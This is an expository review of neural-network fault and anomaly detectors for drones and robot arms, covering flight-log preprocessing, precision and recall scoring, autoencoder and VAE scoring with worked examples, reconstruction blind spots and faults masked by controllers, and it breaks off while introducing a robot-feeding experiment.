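# Learned fault detectors for autonomous aircraft and robots: what the studies on onboard logs show

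## What flight logs record and how a fault detector is scored

A fault detector for an autonomous aircraft or robot is a program that reads the machine's sensor readings, commands and internal estimates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. For a long time, engineers built these programs from physics and hand-written rules. Since about 2016, many researchers have instead trained neural networks on flight logs, the time-stamped records that an autopilot (the onboard computer that steers the aircraft) saves while it runs. Most of these networks learn the patterns of ordinary flight and raise an alarm when the data depart from them.

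*ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) describes flights of a model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan at an airport near Pittsburgh. The researchers altered its autopilot so that a command from the ground could switch off its only engine in mid-flight. The logs record, 20 to 25 times a second, the roll (sideways tilt) and pitch (nose tilt) angles that the autopilot commanded and the angles that the sensors measured. While the engine runs, the measured angles follow the commanded ones in a steady way, and an engine cut can break that relation.

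In *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) looked for faults with a simple linear model that predicted each new value from the last second of data. They updated the model throughout the flight and raised an alarm when its prediction error was more than 4.5 standard deviations from its usual level. In one engine-failure flight, the gap between commanded and measured roll crossed that limit. The pitch signal spiked at the same moment but stayed under the limit, so a detector that monitored only pitch would have raised no alarm then.

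### What a log contains

The Pittsburgh aircraft ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists accelerations along three axes, barometric pressure, airspeed, GPS status, battery voltage and current, the outputs for ailerons, elevator, throttle and rudder, and the desired and achieved roll, pitch and yaw (the heading of the nose). Each entry has a time stamp in microseconds. PX4, another open-source autopilot common in this research, logs much the same data. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, its logs also hold internal states such as the processor load and the state of the extended Kalman filter, the algorithm that merges accelerometer, gyroscope, GPS and other readings into one running estimate of position, velocity and orientation. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 real PX4 flights, point out that the filter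 can pass a bad reading on into the estimate, so the estimate is not an independent check on the sensors.

A log's channels, the individual quantities it records, are sampled at very different rates. The ALFA logs record commanded and measured angles at 20–25 Hz, global position at 4–5 Hz, the wind estimate at 2–3 Hz and the autopilot's general state once a second. The labels that mark a fault come at about 5 Hz, so a label can trail the true moment by up to 0.2 seconds. PX4 users can set a separate rate for every topic, and PX4's *Logging* page gives an example in which one accelerometer logs at full rate and another at 10 Hz. According to the same page, most of the memory cards the developers tried pause several times a minute for several hundred milliseconds, and the log loses data if the write buffer fills up during a pause.

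A neural network usually needs a full grid, with one row per time step and one column per channel, so researchers first have to put all channels on one clock. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) resampled the UAV-SEAD logs to 10 Hz, kept the 87 channels that appear in at least 60% of the logs, filled gaps by interpolating from both sides and put zeros where that failed. On a 10 Hz grid, a 25 Hz channel loses its fastest detail, and 70–80% of the values in a 2–3 Hz wind channel are interpolated. Interpolating from both sides also uses readings that a detector on board would not have yet. *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) aligned ALFA flights to the same 10 Hz and added 17 derived features to the 31 raw channels, including four that describe the quality of the observations. Both papers then rescaled each channel with statistics from the training data alone, which keeps information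 about the test flights out of the detector.

The last step is to cut the grid into windows, because a single row cannot show a slow drift or an oscillation. Wang and colleagues used 4-second windows starting every 0.5 seconds, and Wei and colleagues used 9.6-second windows starting every 0.8 seconds. The rule for labelling a window faulty affects the detector's score. Wei and colleagues label a window positive if an annotated anomaly falls anywhere inside it or in the 1.2 seconds after it, so an alarm on a window that ends a second before the anomaly still counts as correct. Neighbouring windows also share most of their samples (35 of 40 in the *TGTV* setup), so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

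### Faults, anomalies and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from the International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. It defines a fault as an unacceptable deviation in some property of the system, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. Kabaoglu and Sariel use "anomaly" to mean a departure from expected behaviour. For example, if the left aileron jams in its neutral position, the jam is a fault. The aircraft now rolls more slowly than the autopilot commands, which is an anomaly in the log. If the aircraft can no longer hold its course, it has suffered a failure.

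A fault, an anomaly and a failure can each occur without the others. A good autopilot may compensate for a jammed aileron so well that the log hardly changes, and a gust can produce an anomaly in a healthy aircraft. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) stress in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that a robot can repeatedly behave anomalously without failing, and that the resulting false alarms overload operators and lower their trust. They add that "normal" depends on assumptions about the surroundings. A robot built for flat floors leaves its normal range when it meets a slope, even though nothing in it has broken.

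ALFA's labels record when each fault began, because the experimenters triggered it. Kabaoglu and Sariel labelled stretches of log in UAV-SEAD where the estimated state looked wrong, and they do not offer those labels as exact start and end times. Detection delay therefore has a clear meaning on ALFA that it lacks on UAV-SEAD.

Fault detection means determining that a fault is present, and when. Isolation determines its kind and location, and identification determines its size and how it changes over time. IFAC uses "diagnosis" for isolation and identification together, while other authors use it for isolation alone. A plain anomaly score only addresses detection. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026) did all three on a six-rotor drone in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*. They broke the tips off rotor blades and trained a network to estimate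 how much blade each rotor was missing. On flight data, the network classified each rotor's condition with more than 99% accuracy, and about 96% of its severity estimates fell within one percentage point.

Kabaoglu and Sariel sort anomalies into three types by how they show up in the data:

- A point anomaly is a single value far from the rest, such as a spike in the magnetometer caused by passing electromagnetic interference.
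- A contextual anomaly is a value that would be fine elsewhere. Vertical acceleration that differs clearly from gravity is ordinary in a hard climb and wrong in stable flight.
- A collective anomaly is a set of values that look normal one by one and make no sense together, such as altitude rising while thrust falls.

A fixed limit on each channel can catch the magnetometer spike, but only a method that relates channels to each other can catch the climb on falling thrust.

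### Why researchers turned to learning

Large aircraft detect many faults by carrying duplicate hardware and comparing the copies. Small aircraft generally lack the space and lifting capacity for this, as Keipour and colleagues note in their paper on real-time detection. The oldest substitute is a physical model, which uses equations of motion to predict what a sensor should read. The difference between the prediction and the reading, called the residual, serves as the warning sign. This method depends on the accuracy of the equations, which are often incomplete for small drones. A delivery drone's dynamics also change with every parcel.

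Expert rules do not use the equations. An engineer writes a rule, such as that thrust and altitude must not move in opposite directions for long, and the program checks for violations. Such rules are easy to understand but hard to apply to another aircraft or another kind of fault.

Statistical methods, including the linear predictor that detected the engine cut, estimate normal behavior from the signals themselves. Keipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least 8 seconds to settle, assumes that faults come suddenly, and requires a person to choose pairs of channels that are roughly linearly related.

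A neural network can take in dozens of channels at once and fit nonlinear relations among them without anyone choosing which pairs of channels to compare. Records of normal flight to train it on accumulate without extra effort, but examples of faults are hard to collect. Kabaoglu and Sariel report that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly, and causing one on purpose can wreck the aircraft.

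This is the main argument for normal-only training, in which the detector sees only fault-free records and treats anything that fits them poorly as suspect. The usual tool is an autoencoder, which compresses a record and tries to rebuild it. A supervised detector learns from records labelled normal or faulty. It can learn the specific pattern a stuck rudder produces, but it needs examples, and Keipour and colleagues observe in the dataset paper that methods which learn particular fault types have difficulty with new ones.

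### Precision, recall and the curves

In an invented example, a 70-second flight is normal for 60 seconds and has a fault for the final 10. A detector gives one verdict per second. During the normal part, it raises two one-second false alarms, well apart. Four seconds into the fault, it raises the alarm again and keeps it on until the flight ends.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty seconds (10) | 6 | 4 |
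| Normal seconds (60) | 2 | 58 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of faulty seconds in which the detector raised an alarm, 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67, and it is closer to the lower one when they differ a lot. The detection delay, from the start of the fault to the first alarm after it, is 4 seconds. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 91%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 86%.

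All these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Two other measures, AUROC and AUPRC, remove that dependence by covering every threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate (here 2 of 60). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty second scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of faulty seconds, which is 0.14 in this flight.

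When faults are rare, precision can fall sharply while AUROC does not change. If the normal part of the flight is lengthened to 6,000 seconds and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the detector raises 200 false alarms and still only 6 correct ones, so precision falls from 0.75 to 0.03. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that AUROC alone can overstate quality. They tested detectors on UAV-SEAD, discarding windows near the boundaries between training and test data. Their supervised detector, an ensemble of decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an AUPRC of 0.61. An LSTM autoencoder, a recurrent network trained only on normal data, reached 0.74 and 0.15. The supervised detector did much better, but training and test windows came from the same flights, so the result is weak evidence about faults that the labels never covered.

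### Three units, three results

So far the unit has been the second. An operator may care more about how many separate alarms went off, or whether the flight as a whole got the right verdict. Wei and colleagues also score by event: consecutive alarms form one event, which counts as correct if it overlaps a true one. The ALFA paper scores by flight, and strictly, since a flight counts as a success only if every detection in it is correct. A looser rule, under which any alarm in a faulty flight will do, is also easy to imagine. The same alarms from the 70-second flight then give these results:

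| Unit | Correct | Missed | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step (1 s) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Event | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Flight, any alarm counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flight, ALFA's rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keipour and colleagues tested their linear method on 22 flights, 17 of them with a fault, and reported 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, which gives 88% for both precision and recall. One flight counted as both a false positive and a false negative because the alarm came before the fault. The method took 2.28 seconds on average to detect engine cuts and up to 5.6 seconds to detect aileron faults. The dataset paper recommends reporting the maximum delay as well as the average, because one slow detection can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

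Changing the unit can also reverse which of two detectors scores higher. In the same UAV-SEAD test, a linear classifier trained on labels had a better F1 by window than Isolation Forest, which needs no labels (0.32 against 0.23). By event, Isolation Forest did better (0.26 against 0.16). A likely reason is that the classifier's alarms broke up into many short pieces, each of which counts as a false event. These scores use the threshold that worked best on the test labels, so they are upper bounds on what either detector would score in service.

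Two scores in one paper may not be based on the same alarms. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.920 by window and 0.944 by flight on ALFA. They keep these scores apart because a separate module produces the flight-level verdicts, using a language model to classify each flight as faulty or not from the detector's output and other evidence.

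## How autoencoders turn a log into an alarm

Each of those results is based on an anomaly score, one number per time step or window. An autoencoder's score measures how far its rebuilt copy of a record is from the original.

Park, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, plainly explain why they trained their autoencoder only on normal data. They expected it to reconstruct safe records well and faulty ones badly, because it had never learned the patterns of a faulty aircraft. Every reconstruction-based detector depends on this expectation, which is less reliable than it seems.

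### The plain autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a reading x, a list of n channel values, into a shorter list z, the code. The decoder turns the code back into n values, the copy x̂. Engineers call the narrow layer that holds the code the bottleneck. If 20 channels have to pass through a code of 3 numbers, the network can only copy them well by exploiting regularities, such as the fact that measured roll follows commanded roll. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the mean squared error on normal records as small as possible:

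error(x) = (1/n) · Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

The same formula then serves as the anomaly score for new records.

If both networks are purely linear, the result is principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical method for finding the few directions along which data vary most. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, go through the algebra. The encoder multiplies the centred reading by a matrix, and the decoder multiplies the code by another. At the optimum the encoder matrix equals V·C, where V holds the first few principal directions and C is some invertible matrix, and the decoder matrix equals C⁻¹·Vᵀ. When the two are multiplied, C cancels:

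x̂ = x · V · Vᵀ

This is the PCA projection. The code may use different coordinates from PCA, but the copy and the error are the same.

If commanded and measured roll are always equal in healthy flight, an autoencoder with a one-number code stores their common value. If the autopilot commands 10° and the aircraft only reaches 4°, the autoencoder reconstructs both as 7°, and the mean squared error is 9. If the autopilot commands 80° and the aircraft reaches 80°, the error is zero, even if no training flight banked past 30°.

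On real logs, a nonlinear autoencoder does not always perform well enough to justify its extra complexity over a linear method such as PCA. On the UAV-SEAD flights, Wei and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.14 for PCA, almost the same as for the LSTM autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder

Squared error gives a 2 m/s error in reconstructed airspeed the same score in calm cruise and in a gusty turn. A VAE can score the two cases differently because its decoder can output a standard deviation for each channel as well as a mean.

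The model behind it has two steps. A code z comes from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard normal. A record x then comes from the decoder's distribution p(x|z). The probability of a record is therefore an integral over all possible codes:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) · p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural decoder, or the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced a given record, because the posterior depends on p(x). The encoder therefore approximates the posterior with a normal distribution q(z|x), whose mean and variance it outputs for each record.

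For any code z, p(x) equals p(x,z) divided by p(z|x). Take the logarithm, multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside it, and average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The result is

log p(x) = KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) + L(x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. L(x) can therefore never exceed log p(x), which is why it is known as the lower bound. It has two terms:

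L(x) = average of log p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder assigns the real record a high probability. The second penalizes moving the code away from the prior. With a standard normal prior, the penalty is 0 for a code dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 for one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Training therefore moves codes away from the prior only where the improvement in the copy outweighs the penalty.

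*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) prints the identity for log p(x) with the prior p(z) where the true posterior p(z|x) belongs. This cannot be right, because substituting the two terms of L(x) makes the divergences cancel, so log p(x) would always equal the average of log p(x|z). The error does not affect the detector, because the bound the paper then maximises is correct.

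### Adding memory: the LSTM-VAE

The networks described so far process each reading, or each fixed window, separately. An LSTM has an internal memory, and at each time step learned gates control how much of it to keep, overwrite and pass on. In the basic recurrent encoder-decoder, one LSTM condenses a sequence into a summary, and a second LSTM reconstructs the whole sequence from that summary. Park, Hoshi and Kemp used one such detector, EncDec-AD, as a baseline.

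The LSTM-VAE detector monitors a robot arm that feeds people with disabilities, using 17 signals that include forces, sounds, joint torques and the positions of the spoon and mouth. At every time step, the encoder's LSTM reads the current signals, and two linear layers turn its output into the mean and variance of a three-number code. The program draws a code from that distribution, and the decoder's LSTM turns it into a mean and a variance for each signal. The detector can therefore score each reading as it arrives.

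Two changes to the training are specific to this design. Park, Hoshi and Kemp add random noise to the input but still train the network to output the clean signal, a denoising criterion meant to stop it from simply copying its input. They also replace the fixed prior with one whose centre moves in a straight line from a start value to an end value as the feeding proceeds. The code then reflects how far the task has progressed, so a force that is normal when the spoon reaches the mouth can look abnormal at the beginning. The moving prior suits tasks with a known course, such as a feeding or a fixed delivery route. It would be of little use for a drone that flies wherever its operator sends it, because those flights have no known course.

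The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of the reading under the rebuilt distribution. With mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j for each of D channels, it is

score = ½ · Σ ((x_j − μ_j)/σ_j)² + Σ log σ_j + (D/2) · log 2π

This score uses only the reconstruction term of the variational lower bound. It omits the KL divergence term, which grows when an unusual reading pushes the code far from the prior.

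### One time step by hand

Suppose a detector of this kind monitors roll error and airspeed. At one moment of level flight, the rebuilt means are 0° and 20 m/s, with standard deviations of 1° and 0.5 m/s. A reading of 3° and 18 m/s is 3 standard deviations off in roll error and 4 in airspeed. The squares add up to 25, and half of that is 12.5. The other two terms, log 1 + log 0.5 and log 2π, add 1.1, so the score is about 13.6. A reading of 0.5° and 20.25 m/s is half a standard deviation off in both channels and scores 0.25 + 1.1, or about 1.4.

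Now suppose the aircraft is turning. Roll error and airspeed vary more in turns, and the network has learned this from the training flights, so it outputs standard deviations of 3° and 1 m/s around the same means.

| Reading | Score in level flight | Score in a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3° and 18 m/s | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.5° and 20.25 m/s | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The larger variance cuts the score of the odd reading by more than half. It also raises the score of the ordinary one, because the log σ terms grow as the distribution widens. Without those terms, the network could lower every score by predicting a large variance everywhere.

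The same mechanism can hide a fault. A jammed rudder may put the aircraft into an uncommanded turn. If the code for that turn resembles the code for an ordinary turn, the decoder will output the wide standard deviations of an ordinary turn and the score will stay low.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a high percentile of the scores from healthy flights that the network did not train on. At 10 readings per second, a threshold at the 99th percentile gives about six false alarms a minute, and one at the 99.9th percentile gives about one every 100 seconds. Another common rule sets the threshold a number of standard deviations above the mean, like the limit of 4.5 in the linear detector that caught the engine cut. Some designers also require several high scores in a row. At that rate, waiting for five in a row removes isolated spikes and adds 0.4 seconds to the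 detection delay.

All of these rules apply one limit to the whole flight. Park, Hoshi and Kemp let the limit vary with the state of the task. They run held-out normal feedings through the trained network and record each code with its score. They then use support vector regression, which learns a smooth curve from examples, to predict the usual score from the code. The limit is that prediction plus a constant c, which sets the sensitivity.

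In the flight example, a network with the right variances would give healthy readings an average score of about 2.1 in level flight and 3.9 in the turn. With c = 3, the thresholds are 5.1 and 6.9. The odd reading scores 13.6 in level flight, which raises an alarm, and 5.4 in the turn, which does not. A single threshold of 5.1 would also have raised an alarm in the turn, and that alarm would have been false if the turn was healthy.

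A project with only normal logs can't use labelled faults to choose c, so setting c in effect means deciding how many false alarms the operator will accept.

### Detectors that do not copy the present

A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from past ones and uses the prediction error as its score. The linear predictor from the Pittsburgh flights worked this way. The best-known neural version, LSTM-AD, replaces the linear model with an LSTM and fits a distribution to its errors. A forecaster cannot succeed by copying its input, because the value it must predict has not arrived yet. But it predicts poorly when the future depends on something outside the data. Park, Hoshi and Kemp give manual control and changes of load as examples, and a drone pilot suddenly pushing the stick would be another. Adding the commands to the inputs removes part of this problem.

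Transformer detectors replace the LSTM's step-by-step memory with attention. For each time step, the network computes a weighted average over all the steps in the window, giving more weight to those more relevant to the current step. It can then use an event from eight seconds ago as easily as one from the last reading. Wei and colleagues cite Anomaly Transformer and TranAD as examples. Anomaly Transformer also uses the attention weights as evidence of an anomaly, since a rare event tends to have strong links only to the steps right around it.

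Graph detectors model which channels depend on which others. A graph deviation network learns a list of numbers describing each channel, links every channel to the ones most like it and forecasts it from those neighbours. A large error on one channel is also a clue to where the fault is. GCAD, a related detector, builds its graph from Granger causality, in which one channel "causes" another if its past values improve the forecast of the other. A broken link between elevator command and pitch would change the graph.

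Frequency-based detectors first convert each window from values over time into the strengths of slow and fast oscillations. Vibration from a damaged propeller can be obvious in this spectrum even when it doesn't show in the average. CATCH, which Wei and colleagues tested, cuts the spectrum into bands and rebuilds each one while taking the other channels into account. Other designs mix model families. *A Hybrid VMD-Transformer-BiLSTM Framework with Cross-Attention Fusion for Aileron Fault Diagnosis*, for example, combines a decomposition into frequency components with a transformer and an LSTM that reads in both directions. These methods have not yet made training on normal data alone work well on ordinary drone logs. On UAV-SEAD, CATCH scored about the same as the LSTM autoencoder.

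### Faults that the network copies well

Training pushes the network to copy normal records well, but the loss does not penalize it for copying other records well too. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) considers normal records that fall into several groups, each on its own line through a space with one axis per channel. An ideal autoencoder would reproduce only the points on those lines. A linear autoencoder cannot do this, because if it returns record a from one group and record b from another unchanged, it must also return a + b unchanged. It therefore copies the whole plane that the two lines span, including points that belong to neither group. Nonlinear networks can avoid this, but ordinary training does not make them do so.

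Yamaç and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, treating 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the others as anomalies. The network copied an 8 badly, as intended, but it copied a 1 well, even though 1 was also an anomaly. The theory predicts this for a shape that lies within the span of the normal digits.

Bouman and Heskes had proved a year and a half earlier that PCA and linear autoencoders always reconstruct some points with zero error, at any distance from the normal records. The 80° roll is such a point. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, few of these units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Networks built from sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, did better but still accurately reconstructed some points between two groups of normal data.

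In their digit experiment, Bouman and Heskes searched the two-number code of a trained network and generated an image that looked like no digit. The network copied it with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-copied training image. Because they searched for this image deliberately, the experiment shows that such blind spots exist but gives little evidence of how often a real fault would fall in one. Whether a blind spot appeared depended on the random starting weights, and some came and went from one pass through the training data to the next. Someone who has only normal data cannot tell from the training error which runs have blind spots.

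*Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) directly compares two ways of scoring the same test time series with one network, which had learned both to copy its input and to mark artificial anomalies. The measure was VUS-PR, a relative of AUPRC that tolerates small errors in where the labels begin and end. The network reached 4.08 out of 100 when scored by its copying error and 33.57 when scored by its output for marking anomalies. Learning to copy still helped, since a network trained only to mark anomalies reached just 5.90.

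A model doesn't always start copying everything, faults included, as it learns to fit normal data. *GT-PSSM* (2026) measured the test F1 of a probabilistic time-series model every five passes through the training data. Detection improved as the model fit normal data better, whereas it would have got worse if the model were starting to copy everything.

Yamaç and colleagues propose a remedy they call push and pull. They corrupt a normal record x into x̃, feed in x̃ and train on

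d(x̂, x) + max( 0, α · d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃) )

where d is a distance and α sets how strong the push is. The first part pulls the copy towards the clean record. The second penalises the network if the copy stays too close to the corrupted one. With α = 0 only the pull is left, which is the denoising criterion of the LSTM-VAE, and in the digit test it barely improved on a plain autoencoder.

The full method gave mixed gains. On the digits, AUROC rose from 0.893 for a plain autoencoder with a nine-number code to 0.929 for the full method, which combines push and pull with a second autoencoder inside the first and two smaller additions. On photographs degraded by noise, blur, rain or water, the average AUROC rose from 0.504, about the same as guessing, to 0.941, even though the training included no rain or underwater images. On a set of heart recordings, the best F1 was 70.8%, against 60.0% for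 the strongest rival, but the researchers chose the final version of the network using validation data that included anomalies, which a team with only healthy flights would not have. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the kinds of corruption that the designer samples, so a drone engineer would have to think up plausible sensor drifts and stuck controls in advance, a milder form of the work that training only on normal data was supposed to avoid.

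Another remedy stores examples of normal patterns and forces the network to build its copies from them. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) adds such a memory to MOMENT, a large pretrained network that had copied simple unfamiliar patterns too well. The version with memory succeeded on some of the 350 test series where the original had failed, but both versions failed on others. Bouman and Heskes object that such memories also make the copies of normal data much worse. They instead advise searching a detector's code space, before trusting it, for inputs that are far from normal and still have a low error.

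### Unfamiliar data with a high likelihood

A VAE scores records by probability, but it can give unfamiliar records a higher probability than familiar ones. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and found that it copied strongly blurred ones better than sharp ones, at 37.0 decibels against 27.6 (higher means a closer copy). Its AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133, far below the chance level of 0.5, so reversing its verdicts would have given better results. A VAE tends to keep the coarse, smooth part of an image and lose the fine detail, so it can copy a blurred image more closely because there is little fine detail in it.

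Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found the same bias toward simple images in several other families of image model. Within a single test set, the models assigned higher probability to smooth, plain images than to busy ones, and the rankings correlated with how well the images compress as JPEG files (rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.90, apart from one model trained at a much higher resolution). Two of the models still assigned higher probability to simple images when trained on a single complicated image.

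*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) first drew wide attention to the effect. VAEs and two other kinds of model, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

This may not carry over to flight logs. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a normalizing flow, a network that computes exact likelihoods, on 47 tabular data sets. It had the best average AUROC of the 14 methods, 0.86, and rarely showed the reversal, in which anomalies get higher likelihoods than normal data. They attribute the difference between tables and images to size and correlation. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, which are only loosely related, while even a small photograph has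 3,072 values and neighbouring pixels are nearly alike.

By that account, a detector that scores one time step of 17 signals seems to be the safe case, but one that scores whole windows may not be. Wei and colleagues' windows hold 96 steps of 87 channels, or 8,352 numbers, and adjacent steps are often almost identical. None of the experiments above shows which case applies to flight logs.

In the two-channel example, an airspeed sensor that freezes at 20 m/s during cruise also scores lower, on average, than a working one. The lowest possible score is 1.1, for a reading exactly at the rebuilt means, while healthy readings average 2.1 because real sensors are noisy. This gap is half a point per channel, so with 87 channels it grows to 43.5, while the scores of healthy readings have a standard deviation of only about 6.6 (if the channels' errors are independent and the variances correct). An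 alarm that only checks for high scores will miss abnormally low ones, but a second threshold at the low end would catch them.

A more elaborate correction subtracts a measure of the input's complexity from the score. Lu and colleagues tried a version based on JPEG size, but the corrected score still had a rank correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. Two others are likelihood ratios, which compare the model with a second one that represents only background, and likelihood regret, which measures how much the likelihood rises when one refits the encoder to a single input. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these corrections are all limited because each reduces everything the model has computed to one or a few numbers.

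*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) disturbs each input before scoring it. Inputs that look less like a stored bank of familiar data are disturbed more. On standard benchmarks, this restored the expected order, in which familiar data score as more likely than unfamiliar data. The method also restored that order when the model received meaningless noise instead of the input, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with the bank.

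Checking the code instead of the copy does not reliably help either. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a VAE trained on handwritten digits gave other kinds of images codes in the same range as the digits' codes. This would cause a second problem for the LSTM-VAE, because its threshold also depends on the code.

### Faults that the controller hides

Even a perfect model of normal flight will miss a fault that the controller compensates for completely. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) gives, for a model helicopter, the general rule from control theory that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, so faults are harder to detect while the controller is active.

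The controller in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) estimates sensor and actuator faults during flight. It subtracts the estimated sensor fault from each measurement and corrects each motor command for the estimated actuator fault. Once the estimates settle on the true values, the faults' effects disappear from the control loop. A detector that receives only the corrected measurements then can't detect the faults, so the fault estimate is the useful channel to log.

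van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, measured how much a controller can hide. In simulation, a four-rotor drone hovered stably even when one rotor had lost 90% of its thrust. On a figure-eight course, it lost control in every run at 80%. They then cut the propeller blades of a real drone. With 14.5% of one rotor's thrust gone, it still followed the figure-eight. With 21.5% gone, three of five flights crashed and in the other two the drone repeatedly climbed away out of control. Only about seven percentage points separated a flight path that looked healthy from a crash.

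The damage does change what the controller has to do. In their model, thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, so a rotor that has lost 14.5% of its thrust must spin about 8% faster to carry the same load. A detector that receives rotor speeds and commands might notice this. Park, Park and Kim deliberately left out the actuator channels so that their detector would work on different aircraft. When a controller compensates well for the damage, that choice would remove some of the best evidence of it.

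van Beers and colleagues propose a sign that needs neither a trained network nor a model of the aircraft. They take the rotor speeds, subtract a short moving average and compute the correlation between each value and the one before it. As a system approaches instability it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive values become more alike and the correlation rises towards 1.

This works less well when the damage is small. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 earlier flights, in which a drone with 10% blade damage followed nearly the same path as a healthy one. When one reading from each drone was picked at random, each the median for one rotor in one flight, the correlation was higher on the damaged drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%. These percentages are equivalent to AUROC, so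 at 10% damage the indicator is only slightly better than guessing. They are low partly because they include the three undamaged rotors. In the 2026 tests, the indicator also failed to distinguish a rotor with a 14.5% thrust loss from a healthy one in hover, though it did so on the figure-eight. The indicator is also a relative measure, so it needs a record of the same aircraft in good condition.

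### Healthy manoeuvres that score high

The opposite error is a high score for a flight with nothing wrong. If the training logs contain no turns, the network never learns the wider standard deviations, and the reading of 3° and 18 m/s still scores 13.6 in a normal turn. More varied training flights would help, but no collection covers every wind, payload and mission. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) notes that even the ordinary stages of a flight, from take-off to following a path, differ enough to make a single detector hard to design.

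A network can also fail on manoeuvres it has seen. Yamaç and colleagues show that if the code is too small, the network may keep the directions that all groups of normal data share and drop those specific to a single group. Normal data from that group then get high errors. Enlarging the code from two numbers to nine in their digit experiment raised F1 from 0.693 to 0.780. *SCAN* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off for time series, where a network that generalises too much copies simple anomalies and one that generalises too little raises false alarms on complex normal patterns. A larger code reduces these false alarms, but without something like push and pull it also makes the network more likely to copy anomalies.

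The state-dependent threshold helps only in states that the held-out normal data cover. Far from those data, a support vector regression like the one Park, Hoshi and Kemp used predicts a constant, so unfamiliar manoeuvres all get the same threshold.

Another approach is to monitor something that healthy manoeuvres do not change. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) describes a forecaster based on the same slowing of recovery that van Beers and colleagues measure. The researchers tuned it on one drone and ran it on two others, where it detected every flyaway. On one of these, it raised no false alarms during vertical bursts at 11 times the acceleration of gravity, which a reconstruction-based detector would almost certainly flag unless it had trained on similar manoeuvres. Its false alarms on that drone came during rotor-speed oscillations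 that often lead to a flyaway. On the other drone, it classified 92% of the normal flights correctly, which would still mean about eight false alarms a day for an operator with 100 daily flights.

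## Laboratory experiments with robots

A robot arm that repeats one task at a bench largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar manoeuvres. Its healthy runs are much alike, so a few hundred cover most of what it normally does. The experimenter can also cause the same fault many times without losing an aircraft.

### The feeding robot

The LSTM-VAE comes from an experiment of this kind. Sölch and colleagues had applied a recurrent variational model to a robot in 2016, but with only one type of signal. Park, Hoshi and Kemp wanted to combine many types. They used a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, which scooped up food and brought it to a person's mouth. The system was intended for people with disabilities, but the 24 volunteers were able-bodied and aged 19 to 35. The researchers asked them to keep their upper bodies still and take the food with their lips.

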